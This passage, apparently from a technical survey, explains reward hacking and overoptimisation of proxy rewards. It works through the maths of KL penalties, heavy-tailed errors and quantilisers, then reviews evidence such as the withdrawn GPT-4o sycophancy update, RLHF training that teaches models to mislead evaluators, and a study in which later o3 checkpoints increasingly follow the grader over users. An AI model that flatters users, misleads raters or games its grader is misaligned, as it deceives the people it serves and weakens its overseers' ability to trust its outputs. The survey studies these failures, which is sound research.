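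Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a similar result for a system that draws K answers and keeps the one with the highest average score from several judges. If the errors in that average follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the expected loss compared with the best of the K answers is at most 2σ√(2 ln K). For σ = 0.1, this is 0.43 with ten answers, 0.74 with a thousand and 1.05 with a million. A bell curve allows errors of any size, so a bound based on the largest possible error would be infinite. This result depends instead on large errors being very rare.

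Adding judges lowers σ only to the extent that their errors differ. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of 0.5, ten judges lower σ about as much as 1.8 independent ones would. Afrin and Shihab also prove that the judges' scores can't reveal an error that all of them share, for the same reason as in the two-worlds argument.

Buckman and colleagues argue that the worst case is likely when a learner searches a large space of policies. There are usually many bad policies and few good ones, and the data provide little information about most of them, so a learner will probably greatly overrate several bad ones and pick one of them. They cite experiments with deep reinforcement learning, where overestimation is common and typically accompanies poor performance.

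These arguments concern different amounts of search. Suppose a system draws some of the 1,000 actions from the earlier example at random and keeps the one with the highest score. The proxy's average error is 0.001 however many actions the system draws, but the expected loss grows with the number of draws. With 10 draws, the system has a 1% chance of drawing the worthless action, so the expected loss is 0.009. With 100 draws the expected loss is 0.09, and a system that considers all 1,000 actions is certain to lose 0.9.

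## When stronger optimisation of a proxy lowers the true reward

*Overoptimisation* occurs when, past some point, searching harder for high scores lowers the true reward even though the measured reward still rises. It is distinct from linear regret, which is a loss that continues as time passes, and a system can have either problem without the other.

Suppose a model can give 1,000 poor answers worth 1 point each, a good answer worth 4 and an excellent one worth 5. Raters score the good answer correctly, but they don't understand the excellent one and give it 1 point. A stronger search finds the good answer more often, so the average true reward rises from about 1 towards 4 and never falls. A no-regret learner settles on the good answer, so in almost every round it still earns 1 point less than the excellent answer would.

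Suppose a model picks at random among 989 ordinary answers worth 3 points, ten misleading answers worth 1 and one excellent answer worth 5. Raters give the misleading answers a 4 and score everything else correctly. The developers draw several answers and keep the one with the highest score.

| Answers drawn | Chance of keeping a trap | Chance of keeping the excellent answer | Average true reward |
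|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% | 2.98 |
| 10 | 9% | 1% | 2.83 |
| 100 | 57% | 10% | 2.04 |
| 1,000 | 37% | 63% | 3.53 |
| 10,000 | 0% | 100% | 5.00 |

The true reward falls by almost a third as the number of draws rises from 1 to 100. But a no-regret learner would try every answer and settle on the excellent one, which also has the highest measured reward, so its true regret would be sublinear.

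### Measuring how hard a system optimises

Drawing n answers and keeping the one with the highest score is known as *best-of-n* selection, and n measures the strength of the search. Training changes the model itself, so researchers need another measure. They usually take the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* from the starting model. If the starting model gives answer a with probability π₀(a) and the trained model gives it with probability π(a), then

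KL = the sum over all answers of π(a) × ln(π(a) / π₀(a))

An assistant that goes from 50% to 90% agreeable answers has a KL of 0.37 from the starting model. One that always gives an answer the starting model gave one time in a million has a KL of 13.8. Best-of-n selection also changes the probabilities of the answers users see, and if no scores tie, its KL is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.4 for ten answers, 3.6 for a hundred and 8.2 for ten thousand.

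Methods can be compared by the average measured reward they reach at a given KL. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) derives the highest average that any method can reach. In the paper's tests on summarisation and safety, best-of-n came close to this limit, while three standard training algorithms fell well short. A method that reaches the limit may still lower the true reward, because the limit applies only to the measured one.

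### Why rare, large errors matter most

Let an answer's score be s = v + e, where v is its true value and e is the error. Suppose that v and e are independent standard normal variables. Among answers with a score of s, the expected true value is s/2, because v and e have the same expected value given s by symmetry, and the two must add up to s. A higher score therefore always means a better answer on average, although half of each extra point is error.

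The result changes if large errors are more common. In the last column of the next table, the error still has a standard deviation of 1 but follows a rescaled Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has a much heavier tail.

| Score s | Expected true value, normal error | Expected true value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.24 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.51 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.34 |
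| 6 | 3.0 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.42 |

A true value above 4 occurs about once in 30,000 answers, but a heavy-tailed error above 4 occurs about once in 300, so a very high score almost always comes from a large error. About one answer in 4,500 scores above 10. Best-of-n selection with several thousand draws will often find such an answer, and its true value will be close to the average of all answers.

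In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove two results for proxy errors that are independent of the true value. If the error has a heavy tail and the true value has a sufficiently lighter one, the expected true value of answers whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold returns to the overall average as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and the true value has no upper limit, that expected value grows without limit.

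*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies how the effect of selecting on a proxy score depends on the distributions of the true value and the error. When the true value is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, the true value rises with the selection threshold and then levels off. The paper calls this a *weak* Goodhart's law, because further selection is useless but does no harm. With a power-law error, the true value rises and then falls back to the average, which the paper calls a *strong* Goodhart's law. If the true value and the error both follow power laws, the score remains an excellent guide as long as the error has the thinner tail.

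### When a KL penalty gives no protection

Developers commonly subtract a penalty of β × KL from the average score to try to keep the model where the reward model is accurate. Kwa and colleagues prove that this fails if the starting model's scores are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a score above t falls more slowly than any exponential in t. For any target and any KL limit above zero, some policy then has an average score above the target and a KL below the limit. If the true reward is light-tailed, the average true reward of such policies approaches a value no higher than the starting model's as their KL goes to zero.

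The proof constructs the policy. Let p(t) be the probability that the starting model's score exceeds t. The new policy raises this probability to c/t and otherwise behaves as before. This adds at least about c to the average score, because each of these answers scores more than t. The KL is at most about

(c/t) × ln((c/t) / p(t))

which goes to zero as t grows, because −ln p(t) grows more slowly than t. With the heavy-tailed error above, c = 10 and t = 1,000, the policy gives an answer with an enormous score 1% of the time, and its KL is only 0.17. With t = 100,000, the KL is 0.003. If scores followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, raising their average by 10 would take a KL of at least 50.

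The theorem shows that such policies exist but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models and found that the tails were mostly consistent with being light. They searched for text that would get an extreme score from one of the models. A policy that produced their highest-scoring text 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and gain only about 0.02 points.

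When errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, the penalty works as intended. The best policy under the penalty multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(s/β), which equals e^(v/β) × e^(e/β). The second factor is independent of the true value, so the error increases the KL but leaves the average true reward the same as if the system had optimised the true reward with the same β.

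### Errors that depend on the true value

Real errors are unlikely to be independent of quality. Flattery, for example, raises the scores of a particular kind of answer. Kwa and colleagues give a simple case in which all errors are light-tailed and average zero at every true value, but selection still fails. The true value is standard normal, and the score has an error only if the true value lies between −1 and 1. Very high scores then come almost entirely from that range, so the expected true value stays below about 1 however high the score. (They give the limit as 0, but it is 1, because an answer at the top of the range needs the smallest error to reach a given score.)

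Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence in two cases. In the first, the true value and the error are jointly normal with variances a and b and covariance c. For high scores, the expected true value grows like

s × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

They conclude that dependence doesn't change the kind of effect, provided that a is larger than b. Without that condition, the true value can fall steadily as the score rises. For example, the factor is −0.25 when a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5. But such a proxy is bad from the start, since a + c is also the covariance between score and true value over all answers, and here it is negative. If a proxy is jointly normal with the true value and optimising it helps at first, optimising it further never starts to lower the true value.

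In their second case, the true value is never negative and averages 1, and the largest errors tend to occur on the least valuable answers. Suppose errors are never below 1 and exceed x with probability 1/x². The expected true value is then about 0.14 among answers scoring above 10 and about 0.0025 among those scoring above 20. Selecting by score does far worse than picking at random, whereas with independent errors it would at worst return to the average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang give an even worse example, in which the errors have mean zero and the same variance at every true value, but heavier tails for worse answers. The expected true value then falls without limit as the score threshold rises.

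El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommender system whose designers underestimate how far users' tastes drift towards what they have already seen. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The version with the highest measured score, 61,099, scored 986 on the goal, compared with 56,539 for the version that did best on the goal.

### Proxies that leave something out

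Overoptimisation can happen without random errors. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) study a goal with several attributes that compete for limited resources, and a proxy that counts only some of those attributes. Suppose an assistant has 10 units of effort to divide between polish x and accuracy y. The true reward is √x + √y, but the proxy counts only polish. The assistant starts with 4 units on each and leaves 2 unused.

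| Polish x | Accuracy y | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4.00 |
| 6 | 4 | 4.45 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

The first improvements in polish use spare effort, so the true reward rises. Once no spare effort is left, every further gain in polish takes effort away from accuracy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give conditions under which continued optimisation of any incomplete proxy makes the true reward arbitrarily low. The argument depends on a trade-off between the attributes. If polish and accuracy used different resources, optimising the proxy would leave accuracy unchanged.

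### Why unhackable proxies are rare

Skalse et al. (2022) call a proxy *unhackable* if no change of policy raises the measured reward while lowering the true one. This condition is very strict, because a proxy can fail it even when it ranks every answer correctly. Suppose three answers have true rewards of 4, 3 and 2, and a proxy scores them 4, 3.5 and 2. A policy that gives the best answer 60% of the time and the worst one 40% of the time averages 3.2 on both rewards. Switching to always giving the middle answer raises the measured reward to 3.5 but lowers the true reward to 3.

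They prove that if every random mixture of actions is a possible policy, an unhackable proxy must rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. Few proxies come close to matching the true reward's ranking. However, a learner that fully maximises the proxy in the example still picks the best answer, so a hackable proxy doesn't always lead to a bad result.

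Karwowski and co-authors (2023) describe the geometry for tasks with several steps. They represent a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function corresponds to a direction in which the average reward rises fastest. Suppose that in two dimensions the measured reward points in the direction (1, 0) and the true reward in the direction (0.6, 0.8). At first, each step of length 1 in the measured direction adds 1 to the measured reward and 0.6 to the true one. Eventually the policy reaches a boundary that runs in the direction (0.6, −0.8) and has to move along it. Each step now adds 0.6 to the measured reward but lowers the true reward by 0.28. The true reward falls even though neither reward function has changed, because no step available at the boundary improves both.

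### Scaling laws for reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured overoptimisation by letting a fixed "gold" reward model stand in for human judgement. They trained proxy reward models on its labels, optimised against the proxies and tracked the gold reward. For best-of-n selection, they fitted the gain in gold reward with

gain = d × (a − b × d), where d = √KL

With a = 1 and b = 0.2, for example, the gain would peak at 1.25 when KL is 6.25, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. The fitted values of a and b changed smoothly with the size of the proxy model, but Gao and colleagues found no equally clean rule for how they changed with the amount of training data.

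Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, offer such a rule. In their model, each response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all responses is relevant to any given question. If the developers have C pairwise comparisons, the expected gain of any policy is at most

σ × √(2 × min(KL, ln(1 + 2pC)))

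The first term in the minimum limits how much a policy can gain by moving a given distance from the starting model. The second comes from the data. C comparisons involve at most 2C responses, and the developers know nothing about the rest, so they can at best pick the top response among those that they compared and that suit the question. With σ = 1 and p = 1%, the limits are:

| Comparisons | KL beyond which the limit stops rising | Largest expected gain |
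|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5.3 | 3.3 |
| 100,000 | 7.6 | 3.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 9.9 | 4.5 |

Ten times as much data supports only 2.3 more units of KL, and a hundred times as much raises the largest gain by 37%. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend a KL budget that grows like ln(pC). They prove an upper bound on the gain, but they don't prove that the true reward falls beyond this budget.

In the experiments, the gold model had 70 billion parameters, the proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion, and the number of comparisons ranged from 600 to 300,000. The highest gold reward that each proxy reached grew roughly like √(ln C). For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for ln C and 80.3% for √C. When the labels were noisy, ln C fit slightly better than √(ln C). The formulas were fitted to the height of the peak, not to the KL at which it occurs,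 so the recommended budget rests on the theory.

### The loss from a given proxy

Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive an exact formula for the true reward lost by training on a proxy instead of the true reward, with the same penalty weight β. It depends on how the factor e^(error/β) varies with the true reward among the starting model's answers. For the assistant that starts with an even mix of direct answers (true reward 4.4, rating 3.9) and agreeable ones (3.8 and 4.2), the figures are:

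| Penalty weight β | True reward after training on the true reward | After training on the ratings | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.19 | 4.06 | 0.13 |
| 0.3 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 0.37 |
| 0.1 | 4.40 | 3.83 | 0.57 |
| 0.03 | 4.40 | 3.80 | 0.60 |

They describe the loss as growing exponentially as β falls, but only the factor e^(error/β) does. The loss itself levels off at 0.6, the true loss per round from the theorem on measured and true regret. A weaker penalty brings the model closer to the choice a no-regret learner would make in the long run.

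The same paper makes a theoretical case for *ensembles*, which average the scores of several reward models. If n models come from independent training runs, the true reward after training on their average approaches, at a rate of 1/√n, the true reward after training on the average of infinitely many such models. That limit is the best possible result if the errors of different runs cancel out. But averaging can't remove errors that all the models share, and models fine-tuned from the same base are likely to share some. The guarantee is also weak when β is small: with rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the constant in front of 1/√n can be as large as about 5 billion. The paper reports no experiments on ensembles.

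### How much a capable optimiser has to know about the goal

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider an agent that knows its environment perfectly and maximises a fixed proxy for the value of outcomes. They ask how much information about the true reward the proxy must contain for the result to be safe. Their baseline is a capable agent pursuing an unrelated goal, which they expect would leave the world nearly worthless to people. An agent acting at random would do better because it lacks the competence to cause a disaster.

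If safety requires an expected reward of at least V, and the unrelated goal yields about u (including an allowance for its variability), the information needed is at least

(1/p) × [V × log₂(V/u) + (1 − V) × log₂((1 − V)/(1 − u))] bits

Here p is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which the agent could bring about any single outcome. With V = 0.5 and u = 0.001, the expression in square brackets is about 4. The proxy therefore needs at least 4 million bits if p is one in a million, and at least 4 billion bits if p is one in a billion. One pairwise comparison supplies at most one bit.

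The factor 1/p arises because the agent may be unable to reach the one safe outcome a designer specifies. The agent then needs a second choice, a third and so on, and the list must be long enough to include an outcome it can reach.

The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is bad reveals nothing about a similar one. This assumption is the part of the argument most open to doubt, because people's judgements do generalise. In an extended version, Marklund and colleagues group outcomes into known categories whose members share the same reward, and p becomes the probability of reaching a category. If the agent could reach some category half the time, the bound in the example would drop to 8 bits. They argue that similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same circumstances, so grouping them hardly raises p. The result therefore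 depends on whether a few broad categories can separate safe outcomes from catastrophic ones in every environment the agent might face.

### Doesn't moderate optimisation usually help?

Developers train on imperfect reward models all the time, and the results are usually better than the starting model. Nothing in the theory contradicts this. Under a strong KL penalty, the change in average true reward is approximately

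(covariance of true and measured reward among the starting model's answers) / β

A little optimisation raises the true reward whenever the two rewards are positively correlated at the start. For the assistant with two styles, the covariance is −0.045, so the true reward falls from 4.10 to about 4.06 at β = 1, and no amount of optimisation helps. In the example with polish and accuracy, the first steps help because they use spare effort.

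Marklund and colleagues prove a related result called *Goldilocks' law*. No matter how few bits of information about the true reward the designer can supply, some proxy within that limit does better than the best uninformed policy if it is optimised weakly enough. This holds as long as the uninformed policies that look equally good in advance sometimes differ in true reward.

Developers can check the starting correlation by auditing a sample of the starting model's answers. But success at the start doesn't show how far the proxy remains useful, as the recommender with a correlation of 0.8 illustrates.

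### Stopping early

If the true reward rises before it falls, developers can try to stop training near the peak. Karwowski and co-authors give a stopping rule that requires an upper limit on the angle between the two reward directions. Training may continue as long as that limit plus the angle between the policy's movement and the measured reward is below 90°. In the two-dimensional example, both angles are 53° once the policy slides along the boundary, so training has to stop there because their sum is 106°. If developers knew that the rewards differed by at most 30°, training could safely continue, since 53° + 30° is less than 90°. If the limit is correct, the true reward never falls, but training may stop before the true reward reaches its peak.

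Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate the turning point in advance, so developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on optimisation. Karwowski's rule doesn't refute them, because it needs a bound on the angle that the measured reward alone can't supply. However, audits can reveal the turning point soon after training passes it. If the true rewards of single answers have a standard deviation of 1, then with about 800 audits at each of two stages of training, a fall of 0.1 points in the average equals two standard errors. Auditing works for gradual, reversible harm, but not for a single disastrous action.

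### Choosing at random among good options

A *quantiliser*, which Taylor proposed in 2016, picks at random from the top fraction q of a reference policy's options instead of taking the highest-scoring one. No option becomes more than 1/q times as likely as under the reference policy, so the expected harm of any kind rises by at most the same factor. If one in a million of the reference policy's answers is disastrous, a quantiliser with q = 1% gives a disastrous answer at most once in 10,000 times, whatever the proxy's errors.

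The guarantee depends on how good the reference policy is, and it also limits excellent answers to becoming at most 100 times as likely. It limits harm but doesn't ensure any improvement. For bounded true values and power-law errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that selecting a fraction smaller than about √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive, where ρ is the correlation between score and true value. By this estimate, the smallest safe fraction is about the top 48% when the correlation is 0.9, and selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

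### Penalties that notice rare answers

The KL penalty fails with heavy tails because it stays small when a policy makes an extremely rare answer slightly less rare. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) recommend a penalty based on the *chi-squared divergence*, the average under the reference policy of (π/π₀ − 1)². They use it to compare how often the learned and reference policies reach each situation and take each action there, because small changes in single actions can lead to very different situations.

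A short argument shows why this helps. Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the reference policy, and let r be their correlation there, with r above zero. The measured reward is then r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward and has a variance of 1. A policy with chi-squared divergence D can raise the average of the remainder by at most √D, so

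true gain ≥ (measured gain − √((1 − r²) × D)) / r

With r = 0.8, D = 1 and a measured gain of 0.9, the true reward rises by at least 0.375 standard deviations. With the same r and D, the bound guarantees no improvement if the measured gain is below 0.6. The policy that exploited heavy tails had a KL divergence of 0.17 but a chi-squared divergence of more than 400,000, so the chi-squared penalty would rule it out. The method needs a reference policy under which the proxy has a known positive correlation with the true reward and both have finite variance.

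### Repairing the proxy

The other remedies limit the search, so they also limit what it can achieve. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) instead proposes a way to correct the proxy. The algorithm trains a policy on the current proxy, and people compare that policy's behaviour with that of a reference policy. The algorithm then uses these comparisons to learn a correction to add to the proxy, and repeats the process. Because optimisation favours behaviour that the proxy overrates, the comparisons concentrate on the errors that affect the trained policy.

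Suppose an agent in a racing game endlessly circles the same checkpoints to collect points, while people prefer a reference policy that finishes the race. Either lowering the score for circling or raising the score for finishing could fit this preference. The algorithm favours lowering the score of the behaviour people reject, and leaves the proxy unchanged where it already matches their preferences. This fits an earlier bound by Buckman and colleagues, in which one overrated bad option can do more damage than many underrated good ones. The bias towards lowering scores weakens over successive rounds, in case the proxy's fault is that it underrates something.

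On a set of tasks known for reward hacking, the method needed substantially fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. A variant with extra exploration has sublinear regret if there are finitely many states and actions and the true reward is linear in known features. Earlier preference-based methods have the same guarantee up to constants, so the advantage of starting from a proxy has so far been shown only in experiments. The method also relies on sound preferences.

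## Evidence from language models and online platforms

Linear regret concerns long runs, so observing it in a real system would require someone to keep measuring the true reward, or a good substitute, while the system went on optimising its proxy. Most studies instead compare a model before and after training, which shows a gap at one moment. If developers release that model unchanged, users lose the same amount per answer for as long as they use it, but only because nobody has updated it. The theorem's result is stronger, since the loss continues even while the learner keeps receiving feedback.

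### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It withdrew the update within days because of *sycophancy*, meaning excessive flattery and agreement. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), its second and fuller explanation, describes how the training worked.

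OpenAI trains the model on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and included changes to memory and data freshness. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

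Suppose, for example, that the combined reward favours direct answers by 0.2 points, and each of three changes shifts it by 0.08 points towards agreeable ones. With any two of the changes, direct answers still lead by 0.04. With all three, agreeable answers lead by 0.04, and a learner that maximises the reward switches to them. Testing each change separately wouldn't reveal the problem, because direct answers would still lead by 0.12.

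Before the release, OpenAI's results generally looked good, both in offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, and in an A/B test, which gave the new version to a small number of users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the release process included no test for sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the offline and A/B results, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test was a poor audit because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and the new reward signal was based on the same kind of ratings. The expert testers' impressions were more independent of that signal.

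OpenAI watched early usage and feedback over the weekend and concluded by Sunday, 27 April, that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

Later reporting adds to this account and partly contradicts it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on a *New York Times* investigation that included interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four of them said that users in the A/B test preferred the new version and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI said that its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for the model's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy.

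The rollback also didn't end the problem. OpenAI returned to a version from late March, one of the updates that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called too sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions, and it remained the default until GPT-5 replaced it in August. The gap shown by the withdrawn update lasted only a few days, so the months from March to August are more relevant to a claim about long runs. But OpenAI has published no regular measurements of usefulness for that period, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the loss per answer stayed constant.

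*Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*, a *Wall Street Journal* article reprinted by the Greek newspaper To Vima, reports that OpenAI showed users millions of pairs of answers and trained updates of GPT-4o on their choices. People inside the company credited the model with large increases in daily users. Another *Wall Street Journal* article, quoted in ziyunli's notes *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, adds that early versions trained heavily on such choices hardly improved on internal tests of science and reasoning. So the measured reward rose while one independent measure stayed about the same.

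### After the withdrawal

For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the proxy by scoring answers for sycophancy and using the score as a reward signal (*GPT-5 System Card*, 2025). On OpenAI's offline sycophancy test, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early tests with real users, sycophantic answers were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. Optimising the new proxy apparently reduced sycophancy, but OpenAI took these measurements itself, and a sycophancy score used as a reward can have its own biases.

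OpenAI soon faced commercial pressure in the other direction. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. An attached memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI had already restored GPT-4o for paying customers, some of whom preferred its warmth. OpenAI (2026) later announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. Only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that in June 2026, 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI's records on sycophancy and user retention. The subpoena does not establish what the company did.

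Retention can become a proxy even if nobody trains on it. The online post *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* argues that a company that adopts an update only if it raises retention is in effect running a reinforcement learning step, whatever the update was for. Suppose the effects of proposed updates on retention and usefulness are jointly normal, each with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 unit, and have a correlation of −0.2. The updates that raise retention then lower usefulness by 0.16 units on average, so ten of them lower it by 1.6. If the correlation were +0.2, ten of them would raise it by 1.6. Years of A/B tests could therefore erode usefulness, but only if the correlation is negative. It may well be positive while there are still obvious faults to fix.

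### Approval without correctness

OpenAI had no answer key for its users' conversations, but controlled experiments can compare approval with one. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) gave people limited time to judge computer programs and answers to questions about long passages. Thorough tests of the programs and answer keys for the questions provided the true reward. Training raised approval without raising correctness. The rate at which evaluators accepted wrong answers rose by about 24 percentage points for the passages and 18 for the programs. If half of all answers are wrong, a 24-point rise in that rate adds 12 points to the overall approval rate even if no answer improves.

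*Machine Bullshit* (2025) studies misleading language rather than outright errors. After training on human feedback, more than 80% of a model's answers received the top rating of 5, which the paper reports as an increase of 48%. On a test of shopping advice, four kinds of misleading language became much more common: empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and *paltering*, which means misleading people with true statements. On a test of political neutrality, the increases were smaller, about 10% for vague qualifiers and 4% to 6% for the others. These measures show that the ratings did not penalise the increase in misleading language, but they don't show on their own that users made worse decisions.

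Both studies compare models before and after training, so neither shows how the gap develops over a long run. But they are stronger evidence than the GPT-4o case in one respect, because the researchers could compare the same measures with and without training.

### What changes as training continues

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) recorded both the measured reward and the true reward throughout a 476-step training run. They trained an open model with 8 billion parameters on yes-or-no legal questions, using a measured reward that counted only citations, legal jargon and length. The true reward was +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer. The measured reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. In the second half of the run, the measured reward averaged 1.02 and the true reward averaged 0.03.

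On a separate set of 320 questions, accuracy fell from 50% before training to 7% afterwards, mostly because the share of answers in the required form fell from 90% to 11%. The reward gave credit for more words than the length limit allowed, so answers ran up to the limit and often lacked the final line with "yes" or "no". Of the roughly 35 answers still in the required form, 66% were correct, compared with 56% before training, but this sample is too small to show a real improvement.

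The size of the loss depends on the value of a missing answer. Sahoo and Shenk's true reward counts a missing answer as zero, and its average fell only slightly, from 0.9 × (0.556 − 0.444) = 0.10 to 0.109 × (0.657 − 0.343) = 0.03. A client who needed an answer would care more about the share of questions answered correctly, which fell from 50% to 7%. Continued optimisation didn't close the gap in this run. But the reward contained no information about correctness, which made a gap easy to produce, and a higher length limit might have changed the result.

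In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, examined what a model learns to pursue as training continues. They took versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from different stages of a single run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader favoured one thing and its users or developers wanted another, and observed whose preference it followed. Later versions were more likely to follow the grader's.

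The result suggests that training also taught the model a more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. A model that had only learned habits that earned reward in the past would be unlikely to adapt to a newly described grader. This general strategy would let the model exploit a new grader's errors more quickly. The study covers one run and measures which side the model takes, so it doesn't show how much users lose. But because it shows the tendency growing with training, it is more relevant to long runs than a comparison of a single model before and after.

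### Removing one bias can expose another

Many reward models favour long answers, and developers often correct for this. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model with a reward model and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens (short pieces of text) in an answer. They ran each setting with four random seeds. The penalty shortened answers, but the model also expressed more confidence, and its accuracy fell on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with open answers. Its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, didn't change.

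Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed where they had been before training, so ordinary optimisation of the reward model had done no harm on these measures. An invented example shows how a correction can make things worse. Here the penalty is 1 point per 100 tokens:

| Answer | Tokens | Reward model's score | Score after penalty | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and careful | 300 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
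| Short, admits doubt | 100 | 3.2 | 2.2 | 3.8 |
| Short, sounds certain | 100 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 |

The reward model overrates certainty from the start, but this has no effect while the long answer has the highest score. Once the penalty removes that lead, the answer that only sounds certain scores highest, and the true reward falls from 4.0 to 3.0.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed set of test answers are not enough to determine whether a correction has removed a bias, moved it elsewhere or lowered the true reward. This holds even if the testers know the true reward of every answer in the set, because the newly trained model may give answers that are rare in the set. They recommend testing the answers a model gives after optimisation, and tracking the feature being corrected along with others, such as confidence and sycophancy. None of the 30 published corrections they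 surveyed came with the evidence needed to show that it had worked.

### How strongly raters favour flattery

Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, looked for flattery in the data that developers use to train models. They compared the answers people preferred with the ones they rejected, using 1,445 pairs from three datasets of requests for advice and 10,000 pairs from Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. A language model labelled each answer, and its labels agreed with the majority of three human annotators at least 83% of the time.

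| Feature | Advice: preferred | Advice: rejected | Anthropic data: preferred | Anthropic data: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validates the user's feelings or views | 38% | 33% | 5% | 4% |
| Avoids direct guidance | 58% | 54% | 47% | 41% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 18% | 19% | 55% | 55% |

The differences are statistically significant in the first two rows but not in the last. They are small, but they put a lower limit on how much the raters' choices favour validation. In the advice data, at most 38% + 33% = 71% of pairs can contain exactly one validating answer, so raters must have preferred the validating answer in at least 38/71, or 53.5%, of those pairs. In a reward model that used only this feature, the validating answer would lead by at least 0.14 points. A learner that fully maximises the score would choose the validating answer over an otherwise equal one, however small the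 lead.

This doesn't prove that the raters were biased, since validating answers may have been better in other ways, and some people who ask for advice are right to want comfort. Cheng and colleagues therefore also tested situations in which affirming the user is harder to defend. They took conflicts in which a Reddit forum had sided with the person telling the story, and had a language model rewrite each one from the other person's point of view. On average, eleven models told both people that they were in the right in 48% of cases.

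One of the eleven was GPT-5, which OpenAI had trained against its own sycophancy score. The table compares it with GPT-4o as it was in November 2024, before the update that OpenAI withdrew:

| Measure | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Validation on advice questions, points above the human rate | 56 | 44 |
| Avoiding direct guidance, points above the human rate | 78 | 32 |
| Siding with both parties to a conflict | 40% | 22% |
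| Accepting doubtful assumptions, points above chance | 34 | 45 |

GPT-5 did better on the first three measures but worse on the last, where it had the highest score of all eleven models. One would expect this if a correction had moved some of the bias elsewhere, but the two models differ in too many ways for the comparison to establish the cause.

Better preference data helps with some of this. Cheng and colleagues trained a small Llama model on pairs in which the preferred answer validated the user only if people had done so too. On advice questions, the model's validation rate went from 59 points above the human rate to 12 points below it. The rate at which it accepted the user's framing hardly changed, falling from 30 points above the human rate to 27. They used the same automatic labels for training and testing, so an independent judge might see less improvement.

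### Predicting how much a proxy will help

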